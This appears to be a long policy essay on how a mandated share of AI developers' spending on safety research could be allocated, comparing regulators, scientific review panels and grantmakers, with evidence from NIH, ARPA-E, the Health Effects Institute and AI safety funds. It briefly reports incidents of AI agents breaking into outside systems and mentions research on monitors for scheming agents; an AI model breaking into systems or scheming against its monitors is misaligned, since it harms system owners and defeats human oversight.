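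Speed also matters because AI models change quickly. The NRC's work on reactor vessels took about a decade to become a rule, but the physics of steel did not change in that time. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that, in the institute's tests, the cyber tasks frontier models can reliably complete had doubled in length every five months since late 2024. At that rate, tasks would be about 28 times as long by the end of a two-year research contract, and Narayan said the newest models were ahead of the trend. An AI regulator would have to buy short studies that it could rerun on each new model, or study problems that don't depend much on the model.

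User need requests work in the nuclear system because other NRC offices must grant or refuse licences. Neither the British nor the American AI institute can copy this at present, because neither issues licences. Narayan used the British test results to inform Parliament, but no licensing decision depended on them. A regulator created to direct a safety share would need decisions of its own to make, or its staff would have to guess which research results anyone needed.

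### Industry influence on AI tests

Companies can influence a regulator's research even when the regulator chooses the projects. OpenAI proposed that the American centre work with developers on its methods for measuring dangerous capabilities. Khan accepts that the centre needs their expertise but objects to letting them shape the measurements, since whoever defines a test also defines what counts as dangerous. She wants the centre to publish its methods, have others validate them, and keep final authorship. She also expects staff to move between the centre and the companies, and notes that OpenAI's plan for hiring from industry doesn't mention recusal rules or cooling-off periods.

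The centre has already begun to rely on companies for its tests. In October 2026 Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, released a test of models' risks in chemistry that government agencies are supposed to use to judge models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from a partnership with the centre. Meta, one of the developers whose models such a test would measure, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. This is the situation Khan warns about, though it doesn't mean that the test is biased, and a centre with $10 million a year may have had no better way to get one.

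A similar problem arose at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, including work on AI safety. Its chair, Matt Clifford, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to stay on at ARIA. The House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), from the chair of the science committee to Narayan, calls this a clear conflict of interest and asks what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. It doesn't allege that Clifford changed any funding decision. If he steps aside whenever AI safety comes up, the agency loses the judgement of someone who knows the field well.

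Independent experts are scarce, so a regulator that refused to deal with anyone connected to a developer would have few people to ask. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices because they hold much of the expertise, and has government verify their claims. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's emergency agency, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

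### Political influence on research funding

Elected politicians can also influence a regulator's choices, sometimes on behalf of a group that lobbies them. *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?* (Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat, 2015) studies lobbying by patient groups for research on rare diseases. When groups lobbied more, Congress was more likely to name their disease in the reports that accompany its spending bills. These mentions are not legally binding, but the NIH then tended to spend more on research into the named diseases.

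This could be favouritism towards families who can afford a lobbyist. But Hegde and Sampat also found that scientific considerations affected how strongly Congress and the NIH responded, so lobbying may partly work by telling officials about promising research they had overlooked. The study is observational, and a breakthrough could have increased both lobbying and funding for the same disease. Even so, it indicates that a scientific agency responds to political requests it could legally ignore. AI developers have far more money for lobbying than most patient groups, and they could press Congress to favour the safety topics that suit them.

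Presidents can intervene more directly. On 7 August 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, that requires each agency to have senior appointees review new funding calls and awards, and check that awards advance the president's policy priorities. Outside reviewers may still give advice, but the appointees must not routinely defer to it. The order also requires agencies to write grant terms that let them end an award when it no longer fits the agency's priorities.

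Many NIH institutes had funded nearly every proposal that scored above a published cutoff. That November, the NIH told them to stop using these cutoffs and to weigh other considerations as well, including how well a project fits the agency's priorities. This gives officials more room to fund an unusual idea that reviewers disliked, which some scientists had long wanted. It also makes political interference harder to detect, because a rejected applicant can no longer point to a score above the cutoff. Because the NIH was also giving up most of its targeted calls, the effect of this change alone is hard to measure.

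American AI research has come under the same pressure. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the government had sent researchers working with the AI Safety Institute a new agreement that dropped references to "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and asked for work on reducing ideological bias. By November 2026, according to ABC News, the centre had stopped publishing its research, and the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move there, and that six months earlier the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre.

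Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. A White House office directing a safety share might staff it generously and still avoid any question whose answer could embarrass the administration or slow American companies down. Funding it with industry fees would not prevent this, because Congress still decides each year how much of its fee income an agency like the NRC may spend, and the president appoints the agency's leaders.

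### The White House accord

American oversight of frontier AI still depends heavily on what companies agree to. On 29 September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a formal version of industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future laws.

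The companies agreed to maintain internal controls that track dangerous capabilities, have a dedicated team run those controls, hire an outside auditor, and set up an independent board committee to oversee the work. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that several of them already did some of this. None of the four commitments specifies how much safety research the companies must do or gives the government a say in what they study.

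The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027 and aim for a first board review by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company hires its own auditor, so the auditor has a reason to keep its client happy.

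The government's testing of models before release is also voluntary. In August, Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that the White House would not publish its framework for these tests and would share the details only with companies that might take part. The government may have more power than "voluntary" suggests, since ARI writes that the administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it has not specified. Such informal pressure can delay a product, but it is poorly suited to directing research, because a company can agree to a study and then staff it badly, like the antidepressant manufacturer that never finished its trial. To choose projects and see them through, a regulator would need a statute that gives it the authority, money and access to commission the work itself.

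## What happens when an independent scientific panel chooses?

A regulator that can't hire enough experts could appoint a scientific panel, whose members keep their own jobs, usually at universities, and meet a few times a year to rank other people's proposals. A panel could give a mandated safety share more expertise than government salaries can buy, and its members wouldn't depend on a politician for their living. But they have careers in the field they are judging and may prefer work that resembles their own.

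### How a panel reaches a decision

The NIH runs the best-studied panels. In the years most of the research covers, scientists applied in response to a call or with their own idea, and staff assigned each application to a committee of specialists. A committee had 15 to 30 permanent members on four-year terms and 10 to 20 temporary reviewers. It met three times a year and handled 40 to 80 applications each time.

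Up to three committee members read an application closely and scored it on the importance of the problem, the novelty of the idea, the method, the applicant and the institution. Based on these scores, the committee dropped the weakest third to half without discussion. For each of the others, the first readers gave their opinions, the whole committee discussed the application, and every member voted anonymously. The average vote was converted to a percentile, ranking the application against those the committee had seen that year. The NIH institute with the money then funded applications almost strictly in percentile order until its budget ran out.

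Conflict rules barred an applicant's co-authors, colleagues, and former advisers and students from the discussion and the vote. Reviewers whose only connection to the applicant was working on the same problem could still take part. Excluding them would remove an obvious source of favouritism, but the panel would lose the people who understand the proposal best.

### Knowledge and favouritism at the NIH

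The economist Danielle Li measured this trade-off in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017). She concludes that reviewers are both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefits "weakly dominate" the costs. The detailed figures below come from an earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013), which covers 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005.

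Li first models why a committee would listen to a biased reviewer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 and that the committee wants to fund only projects above 6. A reviewer who knows the quality exactly gets a personal benefit B if the project is funded, and so recommends anything above 6 − B. The recommended projects are worth 8 − B/2 on average. If B is 2, that average is 7, and the committee should follow the advice even though it will fund some projects worth only 4 or 5. If B is above 4, the average falls below 6, and the committee should ignore the reviewer.

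To measure the bias, Li counts a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. The average chance of funding is 21.4%, and each additional close permanent member is associated with a 3.3-point higher chance. This overstates the bias, because good scientists get more citations from everyone. Accounting for applicants' past publications and grants reduces the difference to 1.5 points.

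Li's last step compares applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent and temporary members. The two kinds of reviewer have similar scientific records, and many people serve as both, but permanent members have more influence because they typically take eight to ten applications each instead of one or two and attend every discussion. The remaining effect is 0.7 points, or about 3% of the average chance.

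That effect still mixes favouritism with knowledge. Separating them requires a measure of quality for every application, including those the NIH rejected. Applicants for these grants usually have preliminary results, which they publish whether or not they win. Li therefore measured quality by the later citations to papers that the applicant published on the proposal's topic within a year of the review, which is too soon for the grant to have paid for them. Favouritism should help close applicants whatever the quality of their work, while knowledge should help the good ones and hurt the weak ones.

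Li found that committees favoured applicants who were close to permanent members, but also judged those applicants' quality more accurately. Favouritism raised an applicant's chance of funding by about 0.5 percentage points for each close permanent member, roughly as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality would. An extra 100 citations raised the chance of funding by 1.09 percentage points for an applicant with a close permanent member, compared with 0.67 points for an applicant without one.

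Li then estimated what would have happened if committees had treated the close applicants like everyone else. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, or 2.7% of the total, and the funded research would have produced 2% to 3% fewer citations and publications. The invented panel in the earlier example lost its advantage over a simple threshold only when it favoured its own field about 29% of the time. The NIH's bias looks small beside that, although the 2.7% and 29% figures don't measure quite the same thing.

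The estimate removes only the influence of close reviewers and holds everything else fixed, including who applies. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li warns that a field that looks like a club may put off newcomers, and citation counts would not capture the work they never did. Committees also differed from one another far more than this bias can explain. In the worst quarter to third of them, better applications were less likely to win.

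### Do good scores predict good results?

In a 2015 study, which Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* reproduces in full, Li and Leila Agha followed 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Among applicants with similar records, a score one standard deviation worse (about ten percentile points) was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. The gap was widest for the most influential papers, with the worse-scored grants producing 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%. So reviewers learned something from the proposals that the applicants' records didn't show.

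A reanalysis of the same data was much less encouraging. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, kept only the 102,740 grants that scored in the top 20%, since the NIH now rarely funds anything below that. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. Using the scores to tell a grant in the more-cited half from one in the less-cited half would work 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the grants with a perfect score, 17% produced no citations.

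The two findings are compatible. Li and Agha's average grant led to 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 43 citations, but the standard deviation between grants was 574. That difference adds up over thousands of grants, but it is almost no help in choosing between two good proposals. A 2025 review, *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, suggests that panels can recognise the top 2% and the weak proposals but can't rank those in between, where the funding cutoff usually falls. Alternatively, the top 2% may come from famous scientists, whom both reviewers and later authors favour.

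Fang and colleagues conclude that reviewers could pick out the best fifth of proposals and leave the rest to a lottery or to the agency's priorities. For a safety share, priorities seem the better tie-breaker. A panel that can't tell which of forty sound proposals is best can still make sure that the ones it funds don't all concern the same problem. Some evidence also supports letting staff overrule the panel occasionally. About 1% of the grants Li and Agha studied were funded despite very poor scores, and these did better than their scores predicted.

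### How much do reviewers agree?

Scores predict poorly partly because they depend on who gives them. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues tested this in 2018 by recreating the NIH process with 43 experienced reviewers and 25 real cancer applications. Two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of different applications. The NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the study tested whether reviewers could distinguish among good applications, and they would have agreed more if the quality had been mixed. In related work, Pier's team found that discussion brought scores within a panel closer together but moved the scores of different panels further apart.

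Reviewers agree more often about weak proposals than strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81% to 82% of poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% of top-scoring ones. More expertise made no difference to how often they agreed.

The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), analysed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and had milder findings. It measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications and not from the reviewers or the circumstances. This averaged between 0.50 and 0.65, below the usual standard of 0.75. Reviewers who were habitually harsh or generous accounted for only 3% of the disagreement, so training them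 would not help much. Experts chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed slightly more than ordinary panel members.

More reviewers would help. If a single reviewer's score has reliability r, the average of k reviewers has reliability:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Earlier studies put r, the reliability of a single reviewer's score, between 0.17 and 0.37 for research grants. At 0.26, the figure for Austria's science fund, the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.51, and it takes nine reviewers to reach 0.75. Nine reviews per proposal would be a heavy demand on a field as small as AI safety. A call that drew 300 proposals would need 2,700 reviews, or 300 people reading nine each. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the size of the field, estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, and many of them would be applicants.

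### Are experts harder on new ideas?

In Li's data, close reviewers help an applicant, but an experiment at an American medical school found the opposite. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a real competition for research ideas on hormone-related diseases, with cash prizes and a chance at later funding. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers at the school. These evaluators didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was judging it, and they never met to discuss it.

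A librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers compared these with the keywords on each evaluator's own papers. The closest evaluators gave scores about one point lower, on a ten-point scale, than the most distant ones. Evaluators were assigned to proposals at random, so differences in the proposals can't explain this gap. Ranking the proposals using only their closest evaluators' scores would have moved the average proposal by 32 places out of 150.

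Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more faults. Self-interest is a weaker explanation, since the effect was no stronger for proposals very close to an evaluator's own work or for senior evaluators. They suggest that Li found the reverse because NIH reviewers know who the applicant is and debate the proposal in a meeting. An expert may see its flaws and still speak up for a colleague whose work is useful. *Experts on Scientific Committees*, a study of Italian academic promotions with randomly assigned evaluators, supports the idea that knowledge makes people stricter. Prolific researchers applied tougher standards, and the candidates they selected were more productive over the next decade.

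When a panel covers several subjects, a proposal read by three experts close to its topic is at a disadvantage of about a point against one read by three distant experts. The panel should give every proposal a similar mix of close and distant readers, or adjust the scores for how close the readers are to the topic.

The experiment also found a penalty for novelty, which Boudreau and colleagues measured by how many of a proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature. After they accounted for the author's record, the topic and the format, the most novel proposals scored almost three points lower than the least novel. The penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals, and a little novelty helped. The evidence for this penalty is weaker than the evidence on distance. Nobody can assign novelty at random, the estimate uses only 689 of the 2,130 evaluations,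 and without the statistical controls the gap shrinks to a quarter of a point, which could be due to chance. Very novel proposals may also have been worse. Li and Agha's finding that high scores predict the most influential papers counts against a strong prejudice against novelty, although it covers only proposals that won funding.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute, in Boston, is a closer model for a safety share than the NIH panels, which spend taxpayers' money, because the companies whose products it studies pay for much of its research. In 1977 Congress made carmakers responsible for showing that their emission controls would not create new health risks. Neither the carmakers nor the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) trusted the other's science, and in 1980 they set up the institute together. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate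 special prosecutor.

The EPA and the makers of vehicles and engines typically each provide half of the core budget, which has been roughly $10 million a year. Both can suggest priorities for the institute's five-year plans, but neither picks the studies. A research committee of outside scientists writes the calls for research, judges the proposals with help from other reviewers, and oversees the work. The board checks that the selection was fair. When a study ends, a review committee that had no part in choosing it examines the results and writes a commentary. The institute publishes the study and commentary together, whatever the outcome, and takes no position on what the government should do.

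Having separate committees choose and review projects addresses a bias that conflict-of-interest rules miss. People who have chosen a project and defended it for three years want it to succeed, even if they have no stake in the industry. A reviewer who never backed the project loses nothing by calling it a failure.

The institute's best-known work is a reanalysis of other researchers' findings. In 1993 Harvard's Six Cities study, which had followed about 8,000 adults for 14 to 16 years, reported that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest. A larger study with data from the American Cancer Society found a similar pattern. The EPA relied on both for its 1997 limits on fine particles. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data, but Harvard had promised its subjects confidentiality, so it asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis.

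The institute chose a team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, which had not been involved in either study. The team first checked the records against the original questionnaires and death certificates, then repeated the calculations and got 28% instead of 26%. It also tested other statistical models and other explanations, such as income, climate and access to health care. The link between pollution and deaths remained, though it was stronger among people with less education, and sulphur dioxide seemed to matter as well as particles. This finding went against the interests of the companies that paid half of the institute's budget. A later institute study favoured them, finding that exhaust from new diesel engines did not cause lung cancer in rats.

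The institute has also corrected its own work. In 2002 researchers on its large study of daily deaths in American cities found that a default setting in their software had inflated the results. The institute organised a new analysis, which lowered the estimated effect of particles by about a third to a half, depending on the method.

Critics can fairly call this process slow. The reanalysis appeared in 2000, three years after the EPA had set the limits, and it didn't end the argument. In 2013 a House committee subpoenaed the same data, and in 2018 the EPA proposed to restrict the use of studies whose data are not public. Joint funding also invites suspicion from both sides, since environmental groups can point to the carmakers' money and industry's allies can point to the EPA's. The arrangement also depends on both sponsors continuing to pay. The EPA's half comes from annual federal budgets,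 and in July 2025 the agency announced that it would close its main research office.

A legal mandate would remove part of that last weakness, because developers could not withdraw their money when they disliked a finding. But the scale would be much larger, since five per cent of Anthropic's compute alone would be worth almost ninety times the institute's budget.

### Who could sit on an AI safety panel?

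An AI version of the institute would struggle to find members. The three companies with the strongest publication records in technical safety employ many of the field's leading researchers, and a panel independent of the industry could not include them. Other researchers have weaker ties to the industry. University researchers write papers with company staff, and some depend on developers for grants or for access to models. In late 2023, for example, OpenAI started a $10 million grant programme for outside safety research. Former employees of a developer may still own shares in it.

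Li's results sometimes justify relaxing conflict rules, but they don't cover these cases. The reviewers in her data had cited an applicant's work. The NIH had already excluded the applicant's colleagues and co-authors, and nobody on the committee stood to make a fortune from the decision. In the model of the biased reviewer, a large shareholding could easily push B past the point where the committee should stop listening to the reviewer. Li makes a similar distinction in Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), saying that in financial regulation the harm from bias may well outweigh the benefit of expertise.

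A sensible rule would therefore admit researchers who merely work on the same problem as an applicant, and exclude anyone with a salary, shares or a current grant from a developer whose quota is at stake. Developers' staff could still answer the panel's technical questions and leave before it votes. Their answers might be slanted, but the panel could put the same questions to a rival company. Past co-authorship is harder to handle, because a lifetime ban would leave almost no one to serve on the panel. Barring panelists only from reviewing their co-authors' proposals, as the NIH does, would cause little disruption.

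Disagreement about which research matters may be a bigger problem than money. Medical researchers mostly agree on what it would mean to cure a disease. In AI safety, some researchers expect interpretability to reveal whether a model is deceiving people, while others think it will never be reliable enough and prefer to limit what an untrusted model can do. Others would rather study the harm that chatbots cause today. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, doubts that technical work can succeed in time and campaigns for a halt to development. No experiment has settled these disputes, so whoever chose the panel's members would decide much of the research programme before the panel reviewed any proposals.

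A panel that mirrored the field would also reproduce its gaps. If a regulator drew 30 members at random, in proportion to the subjects of safety papers at the leading conferences since 2019, about eight would work on interpretability, and there would be an 89% chance that none worked on control. If no member did, a control proposal would have no reviewer who understood it well and no advocate on the panel. The regulator could reserve seats for neglected subjects, but it would then be making part of the scientific choice itself.

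Averaging the scores puts contested ideas at a further disadvantage. A proposal that half the panel rates 9 and the other half rates 3 averages 6, and loses to one that everybody rates 7. If the first group is right, the panel has turned down the better project. Denmark's Villum Foundation has addressed this by giving reviewers a trump card, which lets one of them rescue a proposal that the others dislike. A safety panel could do the same with a small part of the money. Members might use their cards to support friends' proposals, so the panel should publish who used a card and on which proposal.

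### The European Union's scientific panel

Article 68 of the EU's AI Act already provides for a panel of independent AI experts. The European Commission must select people who have up-to-date scientific or technical expertise and are independent of any provider of AI systems or models. In 2025 the Commission sought up to 60 experts for renewable two-year terms. Under the Act, the panel should have a fair balance of gender and geography. Members must act impartially, keep what they learn confidential, take no instructions from anyone and publish a declaration of interests. This test of independence looks stricter than the NIH's because it covers ties to the whole industry, not just to the applicant, but its strictness depends largely on whether the Commission counts a research grant or free access to a model as a tie.

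The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most capable models. It can send the office a formal alert when it suspects that a model poses a risk across the EU, and the Commission can then investigate. It also helps develop methods for evaluating models and advises on which models should face the strictest rules. It can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, and the Commission may appoint panel members to evaluate a model.

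None of this allows the panel to select research. It has no grant budget, and it can't order a developer to run a study or reserve compute for one. Its work on evaluation methods might influence what others fund. The EU would need new legislation to create a mandated share and put the panel in charge of it. The Commission could more easily ask the panel to rank research questions, as the panel in the interpretability example did, and leave the awards to someone else.

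If the EU did let the panel make the awards, it should not use the same 60 people for every task. A member who had approved a developer's safety project might hesitate to raise an alert about the resulting model. The Health Effects Institute's solution would work here. One group would choose the research, and another, which had no part in that choice, would judge the results and warn the regulator.

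## What happens when an external grantmaker chooses?

An external grantmaker employs staff whose whole job is to spend research money well, whereas panel members vote on proposals and then return to their own jobs. A programme officer can look for researchers to take up a neglected question, back a proposal that most reviewers dislike, fund rival methods and stop a project that isn't making progress. Many grantmakers ask outside experts for advice, but the staff can overrule it and are responsible for the whole portfolio.

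### How ARPA-E's staff use their freedom

ARPA-E, the American agency for high-risk energy research, hires technical experts as programme directors for three-year terms. A director sets a target, such as an electric-car battery that costs less than a third of the current price, invites proposals, sends them to outside reviewers and recommends which to fund. The head of the agency nearly always agrees. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), the law also requires directors to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations.

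ARPA-E collects reviewers' scores but doesn't have to follow them, so researchers can measure how often its directors disagree with the reviewers. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) examines 1,216 proposals submitted between 2009 and 2015. If a programme funded ten projects, for example, the paper checks whether each was among the ten proposals with the highest average scores. Of 165 completed projects, 55% were outside that top group. The figure would have been about 69% if directors had ignored the scores completely, so they gave the scores some weight but often overruled the reviewers.

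Among proposals with the same average score, directors preferred those on which reviewers disagreed, although this result is weaker for proposals with at least three reviews. A high score from one reviewer improved a proposal's chances and a low score from another did little harm, so each reviewer had, in effect, a weak version of the Villum Foundation's trump card. Directors also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative", a word that appeared in only 2% of reviews.

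Projects that directors funded despite low scores were about as likely as the rest to lead to a publication, a patent application or a commercial step such as private investment. Goldstein and Kearney made 15 comparisons and found two exceptions, both for projects whose harshest review was especially bad. These projects were 14 percentage points less likely to produce a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any of the three results. Two such findings out of 15 could be chance, but the sample is also too small to rule out other real differences. For example, projects with low average scores could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 points less likely to 25 points more likely to produce a patent application.

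This doesn't prove that directors know better than reviewers. If scores barely predict which good proposals will succeed, as the NIH evidence suggests, then overruling them does little harm, whoever does it. Goldstein and Kearney also couldn't see how the high-scoring proposals that directors turned down would have fared. ARPA-E wants a few of its projects to transform the energy system, which would take decades to show. Kearney invests with a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies, as the paper discloses. The study is still good evidence that a funder can give one person this much freedom without an obvious loss in the first few years.

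AI safety researchers disagree about which approaches can work at all, so it would be valuable for a director to be free to fund a proposal that half the field considers hopeless, along with a competing one. ARPA-E's directors told Goldstein and Kearney that they wanted several approaches in each programme. Outside reviewers could not have arranged this, because each saw only a few proposals.

Stopping bad projects would be harder in AI safety than at ARPA-E. An earlier paper by Goldstein and Kearney, *Know when to fold 'em* (2020), describes how ARPA-E's staff can abandon a project, shrink it, or expand its budget or timetable. A battery programme has targets in dollars and watt-hours, so a director can see when a team is falling behind. An officer who funds a study of whether models conceal their aims has no such targets, and may end a good project after one bad year or keep funding a useless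 project.

A single decision-maker is also easier to capture than a committee. ARPA-E reassigns a proposal when the director who would handle it has a conflict of interest, and three-year terms keep any director from controlling a field for long. But many people qualified to direct AI research funding would come from AI developers and might hope to return to one when their terms ended.

### The developers' own fund

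No comparable study of an AI grantmaker is known, but several organisations already do the job that a mandate might give them. One is the AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023 with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founders of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Philanthropists also contributed, bringing the total to a little over $10 million. The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran the fund at first. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the forum took over managing the fund.

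The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* from December 2025 lists 11 awards worth more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals about a year after the calls went out. Apollo Research is building monitors that watch AI agents for signs of scheming, and FAR.AI is measuring the gap between models' safeguards and attackers' capabilities. The announcement mentions a "rigorous review process" but doesn't name the reviewers. The forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

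There is no evidence that a company has steered an award, and FAR.AI's study could well embarrass the sponsors. But the fund lost its main protection because a contractor went out of business. The companies' association now manages the fund, and nothing obliges the companies to add more when the money runs out. A law that sent a safety share to an outside administrator would need to name a successor in advance, or the developers might be the only ones ready to take over.

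### The Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute launched a larger fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. It started with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, and later grew to £27 million. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some come with cloud computing time.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a selection process that combines staff judgement with a panel's. Applicants first send a short outline, with up to 500 words on the problem and their solution. Shortlisted applicants then spend four weeks improving the proposal with a "research sponsor" from the project. A panel that excludes the sponsors judges the full application, so nobody scores a proposal they helped write. The project pays grantees monthly in arrears as they report on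 milestones, which protects the funder but is awkward for a small group with no savings.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that of more than 800 applications, 101 reached the shortlist and 60 won grants. About 700 of the roughly 740 rejections therefore came at the first stage, before any panel saw a full proposal. A panel at the end of such a process has much less power than its position suggests, so an observer worried about capture should look first at whoever draws up the shortlist.

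Sponsors may also be able to influence which projects are chosen, because the guidance lets each funder review and score applications by its own criteria. Anthropic was a funder from the start, so the rules would have let it score proposals from its critics. OpenAI joined in February 2026 with £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money did not influence the selection and only paid for more projects that had already passed review. This is a useful safeguard, since a sponsor can't change a ranking made before its money arrives, but it can still look at the results and decide whether to pay for another round.

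The project's advisers guide its research focus. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists seven of them, mostly academics but including a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Another is Yoshua Bengio, whose non-profit LawZero was among the first 60 grantees. This overlap is another sign of how few independent experts the field has. It doesn't mean that Bengio influenced the award, because expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals.

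When the government announced the awards in February, it promised a second round that summer. By August the UK AI Security Institute considered a similar programme in 2026 unlikely, according to its *The Alignment Project* page, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers who had prepared for the second round could do nothing about the change. A compulsory share would give a fund like this a steadier income, but only a legal duty to hold regular rounds would make it spend the money.

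### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 survey of donors, estimates that Coefficient gave about $400 million to AI safety in 226 grants in 2025 and will give about $1 billion in 2026. These rough figures include work on policy and training as well as technical research.

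Coefficient's staff find most of their grants through their own research rather than through applications. According to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a description by the training programme MATS of a placement with the technical team, staff assess possible projects by importance, neglectedness and tractability, interview outside experts, and try to persuade researchers to take on neglected work. They also handle unsolicited proposals and write calls for proposals on particular subjects. One of the programme officers used to be a research scientist at Apollo Research, so he knows from experience what the work involves, and he probably knows many of the applicants.

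A grant can cover much more than one project. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* reports that in September 2025 Coefficient recommended $28.7 million over three years for FAR.AI to expand its technical research team, start a governance team and pay related costs. Coefficient has thus delegated again, leaving much of the choice of projects to FAR.AI's managers, who know the work better than Coefficient's staff do and have their own favourite methods.

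Delegating like this lets a small staff handle a lot of money. Coefficient has about 70 people working on AI safety, or one for every $5.7 million it gave in 2025. At that ratio, around 160 people could distribute the $890 million a year that a 5% floor would require from Anthropic. An agency with the NRC's ratio of staff to money would need about 2,100. The real difference in staffing is smaller, since the grantees must employ people to choose and supervise the projects. But grantees aren't bound by government pay scales, which were one of the main obstacles for a regulator.

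| Grantmaker | Money | Who decides | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | just over $10 million since 2023 | Frontier Model Forum, since 2025 | four AI companies and several philanthropists |
| Alignment Project | £27 million in one round | institute staff, expert reviewers and a moderation board | the British government and the other funders |
| Coefficient Giving | about $400 million in 2025 | its own programme staff | mainly Tuna and Moskovitz |

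The results so far are mostly lists of grants. None of the three is known to have published an evaluation comparing the projects it funded with those it turned down, so outsiders can't tell whether their staff choose well.

### Britain's gambling levy

A sponsor can stop giving to any of these funds, but a company that owes a levy cannot choose to stop paying. Britain recently switched to a levy for gambling research. Until 2025, the gambling regulator required operators to contribute to research, education or treatment, but operators chose how much to give, and the money went to charities such as GambleAware, which made grants. Critics complained that this arrangement favoured research on the weaknesses of individual gamblers over research on the industry's products and advertising.

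A statutory levy replaced it in April 2025. According to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*, online operators pay 1.1% of their gross gambling yield, which is roughly what customers stake minus what they win. Casinos and betting shops pay 0.5%, and most smaller categories pay 0.1% or 0.2%. The levy raised just under £120 million in its first year, more than the expected £90 million to £100 million. Half of the money goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research.

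UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, spends most of the research part, using independent peer review, and therefore controls most of the research agenda. A small portion goes to the gambling regulator so that it can still order studies that bear on its licensing duties. UKRI has planned a programme of £20 million to £25 million a year from 2025 to 2030, which is long enough for a university to hire and train people.

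Gambling operators could no longer choose who received their money, but an argument about their influence began at once. In June 2025 UKRI invited bids for a £10 million research centre and required bidders to work with partners outside universities, which could include "industry". Campaigners said that the themes and the conflict-of-interest policy could have come from the gambling industry. *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (Times Higher Education, 2025) reports that UKRI revised the call seven times in about eight weeks. UKRI explained that "industry" meant businesses in general, and that it would permit work with gambling companies only for a limited time and only where the research required it.

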